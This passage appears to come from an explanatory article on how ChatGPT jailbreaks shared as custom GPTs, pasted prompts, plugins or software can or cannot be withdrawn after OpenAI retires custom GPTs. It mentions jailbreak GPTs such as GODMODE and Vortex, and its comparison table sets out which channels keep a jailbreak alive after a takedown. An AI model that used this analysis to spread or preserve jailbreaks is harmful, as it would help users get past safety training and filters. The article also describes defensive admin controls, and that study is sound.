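OpenAI automatically moved custom GPTs built on GPT-4o to the nearest newer model, a version of GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, so they kept working. A jailbreak that a builder had written for GPT-4o would then have run on a model with different safety training. It might have stopped working even if nobody had found it, or it might have kept working. The same was true of jailbreak prompts that users copied into ordinary chats, where GPT-4o was no longer available either.

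### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI ended custom GPTs in stages. It first stopped people with personal accounts, including paying subscribers, from creating or publishing new ones. The rule was in force by 18 August 2026, when a user quoted it on OpenAI's developer forum in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Existing GPTs still worked, but someone with an ordinary subscription could no longer create and publish a custom GPT as Pliny had in 2024.

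On 11 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire custom GPTs. Most customers on the Enterprise plan, which is for large organisations, lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October. Standard retirement is scheduled for 11 December 2026. The date is later for workspaces that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, and for organisations with an approved delay. In October OpenAI gave that later date as 11 February 2027, but *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide based on the company's help page in December, gives 28 February.

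According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the change affects every ChatGPT plan, but the detailed dates it lists are for the Enterprise transition, and other plans may differ. Januschewsky gives 11 December as the date for all plans. Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, also expects links to custom GPTs to stop working that day. A public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's schedule, even for visitors with personal accounts.

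OpenAI wants builders to replace their GPTs with plugins. A plugin is a package of instructions, reference files and connected apps that people can add to ChatGPT. An older ChatGPT feature had the same name, and OpenAI phased it out in favour of custom GPTs. Gizmodo reported at the time that the change annoyed some developers.

When a builder moves a GPT to a plugin, its instructions become a "skill" (written directions for a particular task) and its uploaded files become reference files. Connected apps also move across, but custom actions, which are connections to outside services that the builder set up, do not. People can still use the original GPT until its retirement date, but nobody can edit it. The plugin starts out private, and people who used the GPT don't automatically get access. For personal accounts, *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* (França, 2026) describes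 a choice between plugins and Projects, a ChatGPT feature for keeping instructions and files together.

OpenAI presents the move as a way to bring instructions, files and apps together, and França likewise describes it as concentrating ChatGPT's customisation features. These product-design reasons are not evidence that rule-breaking GPTs prompted the decision. The way the move works suggests they did not, because a builder's instructions carry over to the plugin, and a jailbreak written into them could too, unless OpenAI checks for one.

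When the retirement of custom GPTs disables public links, visitors will lose access to any rule-breaking GPTs that OpenAI never found, along with all those that follow the rules. A builder who wants to keep offering a jailbreak will have to move it and share it again.

### How far each way of sharing a jailbreak can be undone

OpenAI could withdraw GODMODE GPT much more easily than the launch-day prompt. The table compares four ways of sharing a jailbreak: a custom GPT, a prompt, a plugin and downloadable software.

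| What people share | How someone can withdraw it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to paste | The company can block its wording or retrain the model, but can't recall copies | Every copy, and any reworded version |
| A hosted GPT | The company can remove it for everyone at once | The builder's instructions, and any copy a visitor extracted |
| A plugin | An administrator can disable it for an organisation, and OpenAI could presumably remove it for everyone | The builder's instructions and files |
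| A program that uses a company's model | The company can block the accounts or prompts it uses | The program, which needs a model that will answer |
| A program with its own model | The publisher can take down the download | Every downloaded copy, in working order |

A pasted jailbreak prompt is hard to block because OpenAI has to recognise it, or a reworded version, each time someone sends it. But every copy still needs OpenAI's model, and one change to the model or filter applies to every user.

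OpenAI needs to recognise the jailbreak in a hosted GPT only once. It can then remove the GPT without judging any visitor's messages, as it did with most of the 1,804 GPTs on the researchers' list. But the builder still has the jailbreak text, and Vortex GPT was back within weeks. A visitor may also have a copy if they extracted the instructions, as Shen and colleagues did with the role-play jailbreak.

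Organisations can also protect themselves without waiting for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes settings that let members use any outside GPT, only approved ones, or none. A company that had already chosen the last setting would have been protected from GODMODE GPT during the hours it was online. The setting would not stop an employee from pasting a jailbreak prompt.

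Plugins have similar controls. OpenAI says that since October 2026, administrators have been able to disable plugins for everyone in a workspace or for people with particular roles, and can change up to 25 plugins at a time. Administrators can't disable a plugin outside their workspace, so only OpenAI could withdraw a public plugin from everyone. Because plugins work inside ChatGPT, OpenAI could probably do this about as easily as it removes a GPT.

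Downloadable software varies more. A program might only add a jailbreak to each question and send it to OpenAI's models. OpenAI couldn't delete the program from people's computers, but it could close the accounts that used it or train its models to refuse the prompt. The program would then be much like a copied prompt that no longer works. If a program includes its own model, users can keep the old version even after its publisher releases a safer one.

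OpenAI can turn off every custom GPT on a date it chooses, including those made by honest builders. Januschewsky found no promise that builders could recover the instructions and files of a GPT they had not moved by then. The guide advises them to save copies first, and a jailbreaker who has kept the text of a prompt would lose only the link to the GPT.
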